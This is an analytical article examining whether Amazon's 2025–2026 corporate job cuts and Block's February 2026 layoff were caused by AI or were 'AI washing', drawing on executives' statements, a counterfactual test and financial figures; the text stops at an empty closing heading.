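# Amazon's and Block's job cuts and the dispute over AI washing, 2025–2026

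## What Altman said and what "AI washing" means

Amazon, the American retail and cloud-computing company, cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 staff. Both companies' cuts often appear in lists of layoffs attributed to artificial intelligence. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists Amazon's January cut and Block's alongside those at Oracle, Dell and Meta, and says almost all of these companies cited AI-related restructuring as the primary reason. Sceptics respond with the phrase "AI washing", which means blaming AI for job cuts the employer would have made anyway. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used the phrase in a television interview in February 2026, and his remarks can easily be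 read as a judgment on both companies.

The dates are evidence against that reading. On 17 June 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, forecast that AI would shrink the company's workforce over the next few years, as Day and Soper (2025) reported in *Amazon’s Jassy says AI will reduce company’s corporate ranks*. In October 2025 Amazon confirmed a first round of 14,000 corporate layoffs, which CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’* covered. A second round, of about 16,000, followed on 28 January 2026, and Amazon (2026) told employees that it was meant to reduce layers and bureaucracy. Altman gave his interview on 19 February. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, did cite AI for its cut, but Block announced that cut on 26 February, a week after the interview, so Altman cannot have been judging the announcement. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says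 Companies Are ‘AI Washing’ Layoffs* also got Amazon's timeline wrong, dating the 14,000 cuts to the spring of 2025 and conflating them with Jassy's forecast.

### The interview of 19 February 2026

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Altman told the Indian business channel CNBC-TV18 that he did not know "the exact percentage", but that there was "some AI washing", in which people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". In the same sentence he added that there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). Capacity's *OpenAI CEO* (2026) also quotes him as expecting "more of the latter over time". He thought people would find new kinds of jobs, as in earlier technological revolutions, but that the effect of AI doing jobs would "begin to be palpable" within the next few years.

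Altman made two claims about the present, both using the word "some", and predicted that job losses actually caused by AI would grow. "Some" could mean that one in twenty layoffs attributed to AI is AI washing, or that most are. It is also unclear whether the percentage would be of companies or of jobs, and the two figures could differ widely if a few very large employers were honest about why they cut jobs.

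Many retellings are stronger than Altman's actual remark. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says some companies are ‘AI washing’ by blaming unrelated layoffs* had "some" in its headline but "many companies" in its text. ITPro's *Sam Altman just said what everyone is thinking about AI layoffs* referred to "a significant portion" of AI layoffs. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), a study of how social media users discuss the subject, says Altman has acknowledged that technology executives "frequently" use AI as cover. Capacity printed the full quotation, but under a headline saying that AI was not to blame for layoffs, which leaves out half of what he said. The remark is also easy to misdate, because Fortune republished Rogelberg's article on 3 May with newer layoffs added. A reader who finds it now may think Altman was commenting on that spring's cuts. The original opening, preserved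 in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, put the interview "on Thursday", which was 19 February.

Altman did not invent the term either, although a 31 March article in Fortune (2026) about the investor Marc Andreessen listed him among the people who coined it. Fortune had already used "AI-washing" in a 2 February headline for Rogelberg (2026), *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*.

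Altman made stronger claims later. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 11 March, two weeks after Block's announcement, he told an infrastructure conference in Washington that "almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI", whether or not AI was really the cause. That remark leaves open how many of them do so falsely. In June he told CNBC that companies that talk about AI layoffs are, as a general rule, the ones "adopting AI the least", while the heaviest adopters he knew were also hiring the most, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. This is much closer to the "most" in the retellings. But he was generalizing from companies he knew, four months after the interview that people usually quote, and the published quotations do not apply the rule to Block or Amazon.

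Altman's February answer served two conflicting commercial interests. As Gizmodo pointed out, OpenAI needs corporate customers to believe that its technology can replace people, but it would rather the public did not see that technology as a job killer. Talk of real displacement helps to persuade customers. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026), which Fortune published on the day of the interview, reports that Altman expected AI to do a chief executive's work better than "certainly me". He can reassure the public by talking about AI washing, since OpenAI bears no blame for layoffs that have some other cause.

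By late May, Altman was calling himself "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions*, mentioned this change alongside OpenAI's reported plans to sell shares to the public. The timing is only suggestive, and Altman gave his own reason, that fewer entry-level office jobs had disappeared than he had expected. The charge of AI washing does not depend on him. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, had said in January that it suspected some companies of presenting layoffs as good news. Altman added a usable definition and an admission from someone whose product benefits when people believe that AI explains the layoffs.

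### The counterfactual test

The key words are "that they would otherwise do". By this definition, a company is AI washing if it gives AI as the reason for a job cut it would have made anyway. A cut it would not have made without AI doesn't count, whatever else may be wrong with it.

Other definitions are looser or draw the line elsewhere. Rumage (2026), in *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*, described companies using AI as a cover for cost-cutting or restructuring, which is close to Altman's meaning but leaves out the case where AI is itself the reason for the restructuring. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* applies the term to executives who attribute workforce reductions to AI-driven efficiency gains, whether or not the attribution is true. Taken literally, that would include employers who are being honest. The research firm Forrester, whose January forecast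 TechSpot summarised, uses the term when a company attributes its cuts to future AI although the immediate reason is financial. Forrester's definition matters most for what follows because it concerns AI that the company does not yet have.

The counterfactual test has the advantage of concerning only the cause of the decision. But nobody can observe the same company without AI, so any answer is an inference from plans, budgets, hiring records and what the managers said at the time. The answer can also be partial. If an employer cuts 20 jobs and would have cut 12 of them anyway, AI accounts for eight, and an employer that credits AI with all 20 in a press release is AI washing the other 12.

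### Four links between AI and a job cut

A hypothetical firm sells office furniture online and employs 100 people, 30 of whom answer customers' emails. It cuts 20 jobs and tells the press that AI is the reason. Four different situations could have led to that statement.

In one case, AI has been answering two in three emails for the past six months, complaints have not risen, and 20 of the 30 workers have little left to do. This is displacement in the full sense, and most readers of the press release will picture this case.

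In another, the managers make an anticipatory cut, dismissing the 20 now because they expect AI to do the work later. The software is on trial and handles one email in ten, but a demonstration has persuaded the managers that it will handle two in three by next year. For now, each of the ten who remain has three people's work, less the tenth that the software handles.

A company may also cut jobs to free money for AI. Suppose the firm has signed a contract for an AI design system at $1.2 million a year and covers it by cutting 20 salaries of $60,000. The people who leave may be buyers or marketers whose work no software has touched, rather than the staff who answer emails. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI "costs a lot of money" and that layoffs can offset the cost (*OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026). Fast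 Company (2025) described this as a likely cause of layoffs across the technology sector. It put Amazon's capital expenditure, meaning its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, at $54 billion in 2023, $84 billion in 2024 and an estimated $118 billion in 2025. Those sums show that a company could have had this motive, but not that it acted on it. ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026) also noted that the layoffs coincided with booming performance at Amazon.

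Finally, AI may be only the stated reason for the cuts. The firm took on 20 extra people in 2021, when many people were furnishing home offices, and orders have since fallen. The finance director has wanted to undo the over-hiring for two years. The firm announces that it is "reorganising around AI" because that sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people".

Only this last cut fails the counterfactual test, because without AI the firm would have dismissed the same 20 people and worded the announcement differently. The cut that pays for the design system passes, even though no machine has taken over anyone's work, because without AI the firm would have had no contract to pay for and no reason to find $1.2 million. The announcement in that case is misleading because it suggests that AI replaced the workers, which is a different fault from AI washing.

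The case is less clear if the finance director wanted the 20 gone but did not dare to act until AI could be cited as a respectable explanation. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley report that described companies as using AI as a "license to reduce headcount". Strictly, the director's cut passes the test too, because without the excuse it would not have happened, or not then. Most people would still reasonably call it AI washing. The test works best when applied to the employer's reason for cutting, rather than to whatever merely made the cut easier to announce.

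*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), distinguishes similar causes of layoffs. It says some narrow layoffs may be connected to automation, while others appear intended to free up cash for AI investment or to shrink companies after pandemic-era over-hiring. It omits cuts made in anticipation of what AI will do, which cause most of the dispute.

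### Why cuts made in advance are the hard case

The furniture firm in the earlier example dismisses 20 people on the strength of a demonstration. A year later, the software has never handled more than one email in five, customers wait a week for an answer, and the firm has quietly hired 15 people back. Was the original announcement AI washing?

By Altman's test, the cut was not AI washing, because the managers would not have made it without AI. A demonstration of the software convinced them that the work was about to disappear, and they made the cut because they believed this. They were wrong about the software, but they told the truth about their reason, and the test concerns only what caused the decision.

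Some of the evidence in this dispute proves less than it seems to. Forrester complained that employers often blame AI for layoffs when they have no tested application ready to do the work. If so, AI has not replaced the workers in those roles. But a company without a working application may have cut jobs because it sincerely expected to have one, or it may have wanted the savings and used the future as a pretext. Outsiders can't tell which on the day of the announcement. Rehiring is ambiguous in the same way. Altman's June remark is too, since a company that has adopted little AI can still dismiss people because its managers believe what they have read about it.

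Surveys suggest that some employers cut jobs before AI has produced results, and that doing so is risky. Fortune (2026) reported in May on a study by the research firm Gartner, which found that 80% of surveyed businesses that had piloted AI or autonomous technology had reduced their workforce, whether or not the technology was generating returns. This is consistent with employers cutting jobs in anticipation of gains from AI, but also with cutting them to pay for the technology. Managers have also expected AI to reduce headcount far more often than it has. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected a reduction at their organisations within a year, but only 14% in 2026 said there had been one. The share expecting a reduction in the following year then rose to 39%. An employer who dismisses people on the basis of such forecasts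 could be sincere and still have a fair chance of acting too early.

Sincerity is hard to establish. A manager who needs to save $1.2 million has a motive to find the demonstration convincing, and may not know himself whether he would have made the cut without it. Outsiders have to rely on earlier evidence. A budget that included the same 20 dismissals before anyone had looked at the software would be strong evidence of AI washing. An earlier forecast that AI would soon reduce the need for staff suggests an anticipatory cut, although a company can also use a forecast to prepare an excuse. Jassy made such a forecast four months before Amazon's October layoffs, but afterwards said that AI had not really driven them.

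## Amazon's explanations, June 2025 to February 2026

Jassy made his June 2025 forecast in a memo to employees, which Amazon also published on its website. Most of the memo is about products: a new version of the Alexa voice assistant, tools for shoppers and advertisers, and the AI services that Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells to other businesses. Near the end, Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some current jobs and more in other kinds of job, and that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time". He still expected the total number of corporate staff to fall "in the next few years" because of "efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company".

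Jassy expected these gains to come from AI agents, software that carries out tasks for a user, such as researching a question or writing code. If agents took over routine work, Amazon could do the same amount with fewer people. That would be displacement, but Jassy placed it in the future. He counted more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications "in progress or built" and called them a small fraction of what Amazon would eventually build. He did not say how many jobs would go or from which departments, and he did not mention layoffs. A workforce can also shrink over several years because the employer does not replace people who leave.

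Jassy also touched on the explanation that Amazon would give in the autumn. He wanted to run the company like "the world's largest start-up", with lean teams that had more "ownership", Amazon's word for staff's authority and responsibility over their own work. He said AI would be a "substantial catalyst" for this. But he evidently did not think that lean teams depended on it, since he also recalled joining Amazon in 1997 and working on small teams that got a lot done without anything like generative AI.

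Jassy sounded more reassuring six weeks later, on the earnings call of 31 July. He repeated that AI would change how people work, in coding and finance among other areas, but promised that it would make employees' jobs "more enjoyable" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*).

### The October message and the earnings call

On 28 October Beth Galetti, the senior vice-president in charge of human resources, told employees that Amazon would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles. Fortune (2025) put this at about 4% of the company's 350,000 corporate staff. In her message, which Amazon published the same day, Galetti said the cuts continued work begun in 2024, when Jassy wrote to staff about strengthening the company's culture and teams. She said the aim was to reduce bureaucracy further, remove layers and shift resources towards Amazon's "biggest bets". Some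 areas would hire while others shrank, for an overall reduction of about 14,000 roles. Most affected employees had 90 days to look for another job at Amazon.

Galetti mentioned AI only when answering a question she expected employees to ask, which was why Amazon was cutting jobs while it was doing well. She replied that the world was changing quickly, that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and was letting companies innovate much faster, and that Amazon had to be organised "more leanly" to keep up. She was arguing that AI speeds up the whole market and that companies need fewer layers so they can make decisions faster, not that AI would do the work of the people who left.

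"As Andy talked about earlier this year", Galetti wrote, Amazon expected in 2026 to keep hiring in important areas while finding more places to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains". Jassy had used the phrase "efficiency gains" in his June memo for what AI would bring. Galetti did not name AI in that sentence, but an employee who remembered the memo could reasonably have taken her sentence as notice of AI-related cuts in the coming year.

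A few hours later an Amazon representative, speaking anonymously, told reporters that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions". NBC News' *Tens of thousands of layoffs are being blamed on AI* reports that she declined to comment on the apparent mismatch with Galetti's message. The Daily Beast printed the same denial under a headline that blamed AI. The denial leaves open the possibility that AI was the reason for a minority of the cuts, and it doesn't indicate how many.

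Jassy went further on Amazon's quarterly investor call on 30 October. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat for the foreseeable future. According to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Jassy replied that the week's announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and attributed it to culture. He spoke only about the present, and neither repeated nor withdrew his June forecast.

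In his full answer, Jassy used "culture" to describe how Amazon was organised. He said years of fast growth had left the company with many more people and layers, which had weakened ownership among the staff who did the actual work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, instead took him to mean that the dismissed employees were a poor cultural fit. Jassy ended by saying that, with "the technology transformation happening right now", there had perhaps never been a more important time to be lean and fast. Galetti had made the same argument two days earlier, and Jassy repeated it in the same answer as his denial.

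### The second round

On 28 January 2026 Galetti announced that about 16,000 more roles would be cut. She said many teams had finalized their changes in October, but others "did not complete that work until now". She wrote that Amazon did not plan a "new rhythm" of broad cuts every few months, although each team would continue to make adjustments. The message, as Amazon published it, does not mention AI; the closest it comes is a remark that the world is "changing faster than ever". According to Digital Watch's *Experts dismiss AI link in Amazon’s major 16,000 job cuts*, the company again insisted that it was streamlining its operations, not replacing workers with AI.

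Outside reporting gives some support to the claim that the January cuts completed what October's had begun. On the day of the first announcement, Michigan Public (2025) cited earlier news reports, based on company insiders, that as many as 30,000 corporate jobs could go. The two rounds total exactly 30,000, or 8.6% of corporate staff. If Amazon carried out a single plan in two stages, Jassy's October explanation probably covers both rounds. The leak also suggests that Amazon's managers knew in October that the 14,000 cuts announced then might be less than half of the total.

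### The case for Amazon's account

Jassy's theory that layers of management slow large companies down is plausible, and it does not depend on AI. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing company adds managers, and then managers of those managers. Decisions that a team could once make for itself then have to go to more senior managers. Jassy was particularly concerned about what Amazon calls two-way-door decisions, which the company can easily reverse.

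Suppose a team wants to try new wording on a refund page and could restore the old wording within an hour. If five managers have to approve the trial in turn and each takes two days, the team waits ten working days to make a change that carries almost no risk. With three managers, it waits six. The team may also be less tempted to drop the idea, and so less prone to the loss of ownership that Jassy described.

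A reorganisation of this kind can also remove jobs on the scale of Amazon's cuts without any new software. If every manager in a company of 350,000 has five direct reports, the company has about 70,000 managers and eight levels below the chief executive. If every manager had seven direct reports, the company would need about 20,000 fewer managers and one fewer level. Amazon's real numbers may be quite different.

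Amazon's history also fits its explanation that it was removing layers. Galetti traced that work to 2024, before Jassy forecast that AI would reduce the company's staff, and Amazon had already cut 27,000 jobs in 2023. It would probably have gone on removing layers even if it had not expected AI to reduce its staff. Amazon had also grown, but the figure usually cited, Fortune's report that its workforce doubled during the pandemic, covers the whole company, which employs about 1.56 million people, most of them outside its offices. It does not show how many layers the offices gained.

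Jassy's denial also has some weight because he had a commercial reason to say the opposite. AWS sells AI agents to companies that want to save labour, and earlier on the same call he had boasted that one of its products had saved customers 700,000 hours of manual work in the year to date. Saying that AI had let Amazon itself do without 14,000 people would have advertised the product. But he also had a reason to deny it, because few of Amazon's more than 300,000 remaining corporate employees would have welcomed the claim.

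In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely passed on a breakdown of the October layoffs in Washington State, where Amazon has its headquarters. Of the 2,300 people laid off there, 25% (about 575) were software engineers and 20% (about 460) were managers. Gergely thought this counted against Amazon's explanation that it was removing layers, because a company doing that ought to be cutting managers, and most of these people were not managers.

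His objection is partly right. In a hierarchy, the share of managers is roughly one divided by their average number of direct reports. If Amazon's managers had eight reports each, they would make up about an eighth of the staff, and a fifth of the layoffs would be well above their share. If they had five each, a fifth would match their share, and the layoffs would not have flattened the company. Unless that average is known, the 20% figure could support either side. Even if managers had eight reports each, removing layers would directly explain only the cuts to managers' jobs. The other four-fifths must have been cut for some other reason, perhaps the "shifting resources" that Galetti mentioned in the same sentence as layers. Washington also accounted for only about a sixth of the 14,000 job cuts, and layoffs at a headquarters may not be typical.

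The share of software engineers among those laid off is also weak evidence that AI displaced workers, even though writing code is among the tasks AI does best. Engineers made up a quarter of the layoffs, but they are presumably a large part of Amazon's staff in Washington, so that may be no more than their share of the workforce there.

The cuts also fell across different kinds of work. In October they affected gaming, cloud computing and logistics, among other divisions, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs as AI drives restructuring across tech* (2025). In January they affected cloud computing, retail, human resources and media, as Retail Insight Network reported. AI could hardly have become able to do the work of all these units at once. The spread looks more like the result of a company-wide target that each division had to meet, which is equally consistent with removing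 layers and with saving money.

N. Lee Plumb, his team's head of "AI enablement", was among those who left in January. He said in the Daily Herald's *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated* that he had used Amazon's AI coding tool so heavily that the company flagged him as one of its top users. Jassy had written in June that employees who embraced AI would be "well-positioned", but in this one case embracing it did not protect the employee.

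Jassy also came close to admitting over-hiring when he said that fast growth leaves a company with "a lot more people than what you had before". Reuters, as cited by Chain Store Age, went further and described the October cuts as part of an effort to reduce expenses and correct excessive hiring during the pandemic. Arne Knudson, a software manager who had spent 18 years at Amazon, doubted that over-hiring was the reason. He told Gergely that the company would not have kept surplus staff for three years after the boom. He also said he did not believe AI was accurate enough to replace 30,000 people. His first point is the weaker one, because a company can dismiss many of the people it hired in a boom and still keep the layers it created to manage them.

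### Do the statements contradict one another?

Read carefully, Amazon's explanations contradict each other little, if at all. Jassy could expect AI to reduce corporate staff over several years and also know that it had not taken over the jobs he was cutting in October. His words "not right now, at least" are consistent with both. Galetti could believe that AI made speed more urgent without believing that it had replaced anyone.

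"AI-driven" can mean that AI now does the work, which Jassy denied and Galetti never claimed. It can also have the wider sense of the counterfactual test. In that sense, Galetti attributed the decision partly to AI, as did Jassy in the last sentence of his answer. If Amazon made 5,000 cuts sooner because AI had sped up competition, AI caused the timing of those cuts. The work that began in 2024 suggests that Amazon would have made some of the cuts anyway, but its statements don't show how many.

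Jassy's denial does not clearly rule out cuts made in anticipation of AI either. A manager who has to remove ten jobs to flatten a department might choose the team that prepares financial reports because he expects an agent to be writing most of them by next year. He could truthfully say that he is removing a layer and that AI is not doing the work now, even though his expectations about AI decided who lost their jobs. Jassy had told every manager in the company to expect this kind of change, so some of them probably reasoned this way. This is a guess, and Amazon has not confirmed it.

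The claim that the cuts were "not really financially driven" is harder to accept at face value. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Jassy as having cut costs aggressively since he succeeded Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, in 2021. He may have meant only that the company was not in trouble, which was true. Revenue rose 12% year on year in the third quarter of 2025, and operating income was $17.4 billion even after two large one-off charges. But a profitable company can still want to lower its costs, and dismissing thousands of well-paid people is an obvious way to do that.

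### How Amazon joined the list of companies that blamed AI

Reporters had only Galetti's message when they wrote the first stories, and AI was the most newsworthy thing in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025) described the cuts as "driven in part" by Amazon's adoption of AI. NBC News went further, writing that Amazon had called AI a leading cause. It cited Galetti's sentences about a quickly changing world and faster innovation, but she had not called AI a cause of the cuts in them. BBC's *The AI job cuts are here* was more careful, saying that Amazon had joined a growing list of companies that "pointed to" AI as a reason, which is a fair description of the October message taken alone.

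In December, after Jassy's denial, a report from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a member of the US House of Representatives, still named Amazon first among 14 companies whose layoffs were "linked to AI restructuring". It is unclear from the word "linked" whether the employer or someone else made the connection.

Galetti's January message cited layers and bureaucracy, not AI, but some outlets used older statements to link the January cuts to AI. NDTV wrote that Amazon had cut 16,000 jobs "citing" AI, and supported this with Galetti's October message, which was about the earlier 14,000 cuts. Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026) put Jassy's June forecast directly after the news of the 16,000 cuts, and CBS News put it just after a count of job cuts that employers had attributed to AI. Neither placement is false, but readers could easily think that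 Jassy had been explaining the layoffs. The Daily Herald wrote that many people had "assumed" this, but it still described his forecast as a "push" to reduce the workforce.

Jassy therefore did not attribute the 2025 cuts to AI efficiencies. The mistake usually comes from reading his June sentence as an explanation of the cuts, which had not yet happened when he wrote it.

Amazon is partly to blame for the confusion. Galetti raised the question of why a successful company was cutting jobs, and her answer was about AI. Taken alone, that paragraph was a good reason to put Amazon on the list, and the earnings call was an equally good reason to leave it off.

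### Did the cuts help to pay for AI?

Some outlets argued that Amazon cut the jobs to free money for AI. The Washington Examiner made the point in a January headline, *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*. Verdict argued that Amazon's profits do not cover the data centres it wants to build, so it has to borrow, and that layoffs help to provide the healthy finances and strong cash flow that lenders want to see. On this view, AI did cause the layoffs, "but not in the way many have assumed".

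Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, told investors on the October call to expect capital expenditure of about $125 billion in 2025 and more in 2026. He said it went mainly to AWS, to meet demand for AI and other cloud services and to develop the company's own chips. The final figure for 2025 was about $131 billion, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon Q4 sales top Street; forecasts $200 billion in 2026 cap expenditures*. In February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion for the year. Not all of this is for AI. Jassy's list of opportunities also included robotics and satellites, and GeekWire points out that the total covers Amazon's warehouses and delivery network. Jassy said most of it would go to AWS, but some of the spending there supports ordinary computing.

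Estimates of the payroll saved are much smaller. Baxtel, a website about data centres, assumed that each of 30,000 employees cost $200,000 a year, which gives $6 billion. Gergely had estimated $2 billion to $4 billion for the first 14,000. At the same rate, 30,000 cuts would save between $4.3 billion and $8.6 billion, a range that includes Baxtel's figure. Both estimates come from outsiders, and neither allows for employees who found other jobs inside Amazon. Severance offset part of the saving, and Amazon recorded $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs in the third quarter of 2025.

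| Amount to compare with a $6 billion annual saving | Size | Saving as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | $200 billion | 3% |
| Increase in capital expenditure from 2025 to 2026 | $69 billion | about 9% |
| Free cash flow, year to September 2025 | $14.8 billion | about 40% |

The $6 billion saved by cutting 30,000 jobs would cover only about 11 days of Amazon's planned spending, so paying for construction is an implausible reason for the cuts. Gergely reached a similar conclusion in November from the first 14,000 cuts. He added that Amazon had ample money, with $93 billion in reserves and $32 billion in free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure).

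But the second of those figures was too high. On the October call, Jassy said free cash flow for the previous 12 months was $14.8 billion. It had been $38.2 billion in 2024. Capital expenditure accounted for most of the drop, and Amazon had less cash to spare than Gergely supposed. An extra $6 billion a year is substantial compared with $14.8 billion, and it would also matter to lenders and investors who were watching free cash flow fall.

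There is also an accounting reason to take the theory seriously. A company spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use the building and equipment, as depreciation, while salaries come out of profits straight away. If servers last five years, buying $30 billion of them reduces profits by $6 billion a year, which an annual payroll saving of $6 billion would offset. Olsavsky told investors in October that depreciation on new data centres was already affecting AWS's profit margins. Layoffs would help a finance department protect those margins, even though the savings could never have paid for the data centres.

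It is unclear whether Amazon's managers reasoned like this. Olsavsky reported the severance costs and the capital expenditure separately, without connecting them, and Jassy denied a financial motive. The best evidence for one in Amazon's own words is Galetti's phrase in October about "shifting resources" towards the company's "biggest bets". AI is plainly one of those bets, but by "resources" she may have meant people as much as money.

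## Block's explanation in February 2026

Block runs Square, which handles card payments for shops and restaurants; Cash App, which consumers use to send, spend and borrow money; and Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments. It also has smaller music streaming and bitcoin businesses. On 26 February 2026, Block published its results for the last quarter of 2025 and announced that it would cut its staff by nearly half.

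Amazon's managers had left AI's role in their layoffs unclear, but Dorsey made AI the centre of his explanation for Block's. He gave that explanation three times that day, in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, in his opening remarks on the earnings call, and in a note to staff that he posted online as @jack. He called AI "intelligence tools" throughout.

### Dorsey's argument

Dorsey began by saying that Block was not in financial trouble, and he presented the cut as a choice about how to run a healthy company. Block measures its growth by gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells. Gross profit was 24% higher in the fourth quarter than a year earlier. Operating income had risen from $13 million to $485 million.

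He then claimed that "a significantly smaller team", using the tools Block was building, could do more and better work, and that Block was already seeing this internally. In the note to staff, he credited both the tools and "smaller and flatter teams", so even his own explanation involved a reorganisation as well as AI.

Dorsey's next premise was that the tools were improving faster every week. The size of the cut depends heavily on this premise. If AI can do the work of 1,000 people today and 4,000 in a year, a company that cuts only 1,000 jobs now will have to cut another 3,000 later. He told staff that he could cut gradually over months or years or act at once, and that repeated rounds would destroy morale, focus and the trust of customers and shareholders.

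That is a reasonable point about morale, but he left out an advantage of gradual cuts. A company that cuts in stages can stop if the tools disappoint, instead of having to rehire people. Dorsey did accept that Block might have chosen wrongly in some cases, and said it had built in flexibility to allow for this. In an April podcast interview, published as Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*, he confirmed that Block had made mistakes but gave no examples.

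Finally, he forecast that within a year the majority of companies would reach the same conclusion and make "similar structural changes". He thought most companies were late. The forecast runs to February 2027, but it will be hard to score because he did not say how large a change would count as similar. His colleagues were more careful. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief and chief operating officer, thought other companies were heading the same way, but each at its own pace. Owen Jennings, who runs product, operations and customer support, declined to predict what others would do. He added that fewer engineers per product might simply mean more products and more technology companies.

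The forecast makes the decision look less drastic, since employees who were going to lose their jobs anyway lose less by losing them early. Dorsey used it this way when he wrote that he would rather get there "honestly and on our own terms" than have the change forced on him. But the forecast is not evidence that Block needed only 6,000 people.

### The terms of the cut

Block had more than 10,000 employees and planned to keep just under 6,000. Some of the more than 4,000 others would leave directly, and some would enter consultation, the formal process that many countries require before a large layoff. Laid-off employees in the United States received 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service, six months of health care, shares that continued to vest until the end of May, their work devices and $5,000. Dorsey promised similar support elsewhere, depending on local rules.

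Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the American securities regulator, estimated the cost at $450 million to $500 million, or at most about $125,000 for each person who left. Block expected to finish by the end of June. The notice gives a formal reason for the plan, which was to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". That sentence doesn't mention AI, but companies tend to use such wording in these notices whatever the cause, and Block attached Dorsey's letter to the same document. Block also listed the expected benefits of AI tools among the things that might not work out.

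Block raised its forecasts on the same day. It now expected gross profit to rise 18% in 2026, to $12.2 billion, and adjusted operating income, its preferred measure of profit, to rise 54%, from $2.08 billion to $3.2 billion. At Block's 2025 profit margin, the higher gross profit would have produced about $2.45 billion in adjusted operating income. The other $750 million depended on a wider margin. Ahuja told investors that the forecast reflected lower costs, with the full benefit arriving in the second half of the year.

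She also attributed the wider margin to efficiency gained from AI. But cutting 4,000 jobs lowers a company's costs whether or not AI can do the work. In the forecast, Block's managers promised investors growth with a much smaller staff, which is some evidence that they believed their own argument.

### Goose and the two years before the cut

In *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, a Fortune interview published on 6 March, Estrada (2026) asked Ahuja why Block had cut so many jobs then. Ahuja replied that the decision had followed "a two-year journey" and emphasized Goose, an AI agent Block had built and had been using internally for about 18 months.

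Goose is a program that employees can run on their own computers. It connects to a language model, from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer, and lets the model act in other software. Dhanji Prasanna, Block's chief technology officer, gave an example in Sequoia Capital's autumn 2025 podcast *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*. An employee asks for a third-quarter marketing report, and Goose looks up the figures in the company's database, draws the charts, puts them into a document and can email it to whoever needs it. Goose has the same access rights as the person using it, so a salesperson's Goose cannot open the finance department's files. Block also made the program's code public, so other companies can use it.

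Software engineers used Goose for larger tasks. Jones (2026), in *Building an AI Native Engineering Org*, a talk about her time leading the spread of AI at Block, described a conversation in the company's chat system. One developer suspected a bug, and another asked Goose to look into it. Goose found the faulty lines and offered three ways to repair them. The developers picked one, and Goose wrote the code for them to review. The exchange took five minutes.

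For much of those two years, however, the tools did not make Block noticeably faster. Jones said that when about 90% of engineers were already using AI regularly to write code, Dorsey told her he was convinced they were not using it at all, because customers were not getting new features any sooner. She had the usage figures and bills to prove that engineers were using it, but he was right that new features were not reaching customers any sooner.

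Dorsey discounted the figure of nine in ten engineers working with AI because he could see no result from it. This is useful evidence about his sincerity, since a chief executive looking for an excuse to cut jobs could have announced the figure.

In about June 2025 Jones chose 50 engineers from the most important teams and had them spend 30% of their time making the company's code easier for AI agents to work with. They wrote files explaining how each codebase was organised and what an agent must not do in it. After three months, AI was writing 69% more code and agents were submitting 21 times as many changes by themselves. One team finished its planned work a week into a work cycle, took on more, and ran out again the following week. But engineers were now producing three or four times as many changes as before, and their colleagues could not review them all. Jones used AI reviewers to help,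 but said she had not solved the problem.

Block's managers say that the decisive improvement came in December 2025. A company like Block has a lot of old, complicated code, and Prasanna had said in the autumn that engineers still needed to write much of it by hand because AI could not handle systems of that size. Dorsey said the models available by December could. Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, reports that Dorsey and his executives tried them over the holidays and came back agreeing that the company should be smaller. Prasanna had described the limitation before anyone at Block had to justify a layoff, which makes it easier to believe that it was real and that overcoming it changed their minds. But Block announced the cut less than three months after the improvement, so it had little time to find out what the new models could do in everyday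 work.

### How much the evidence supports

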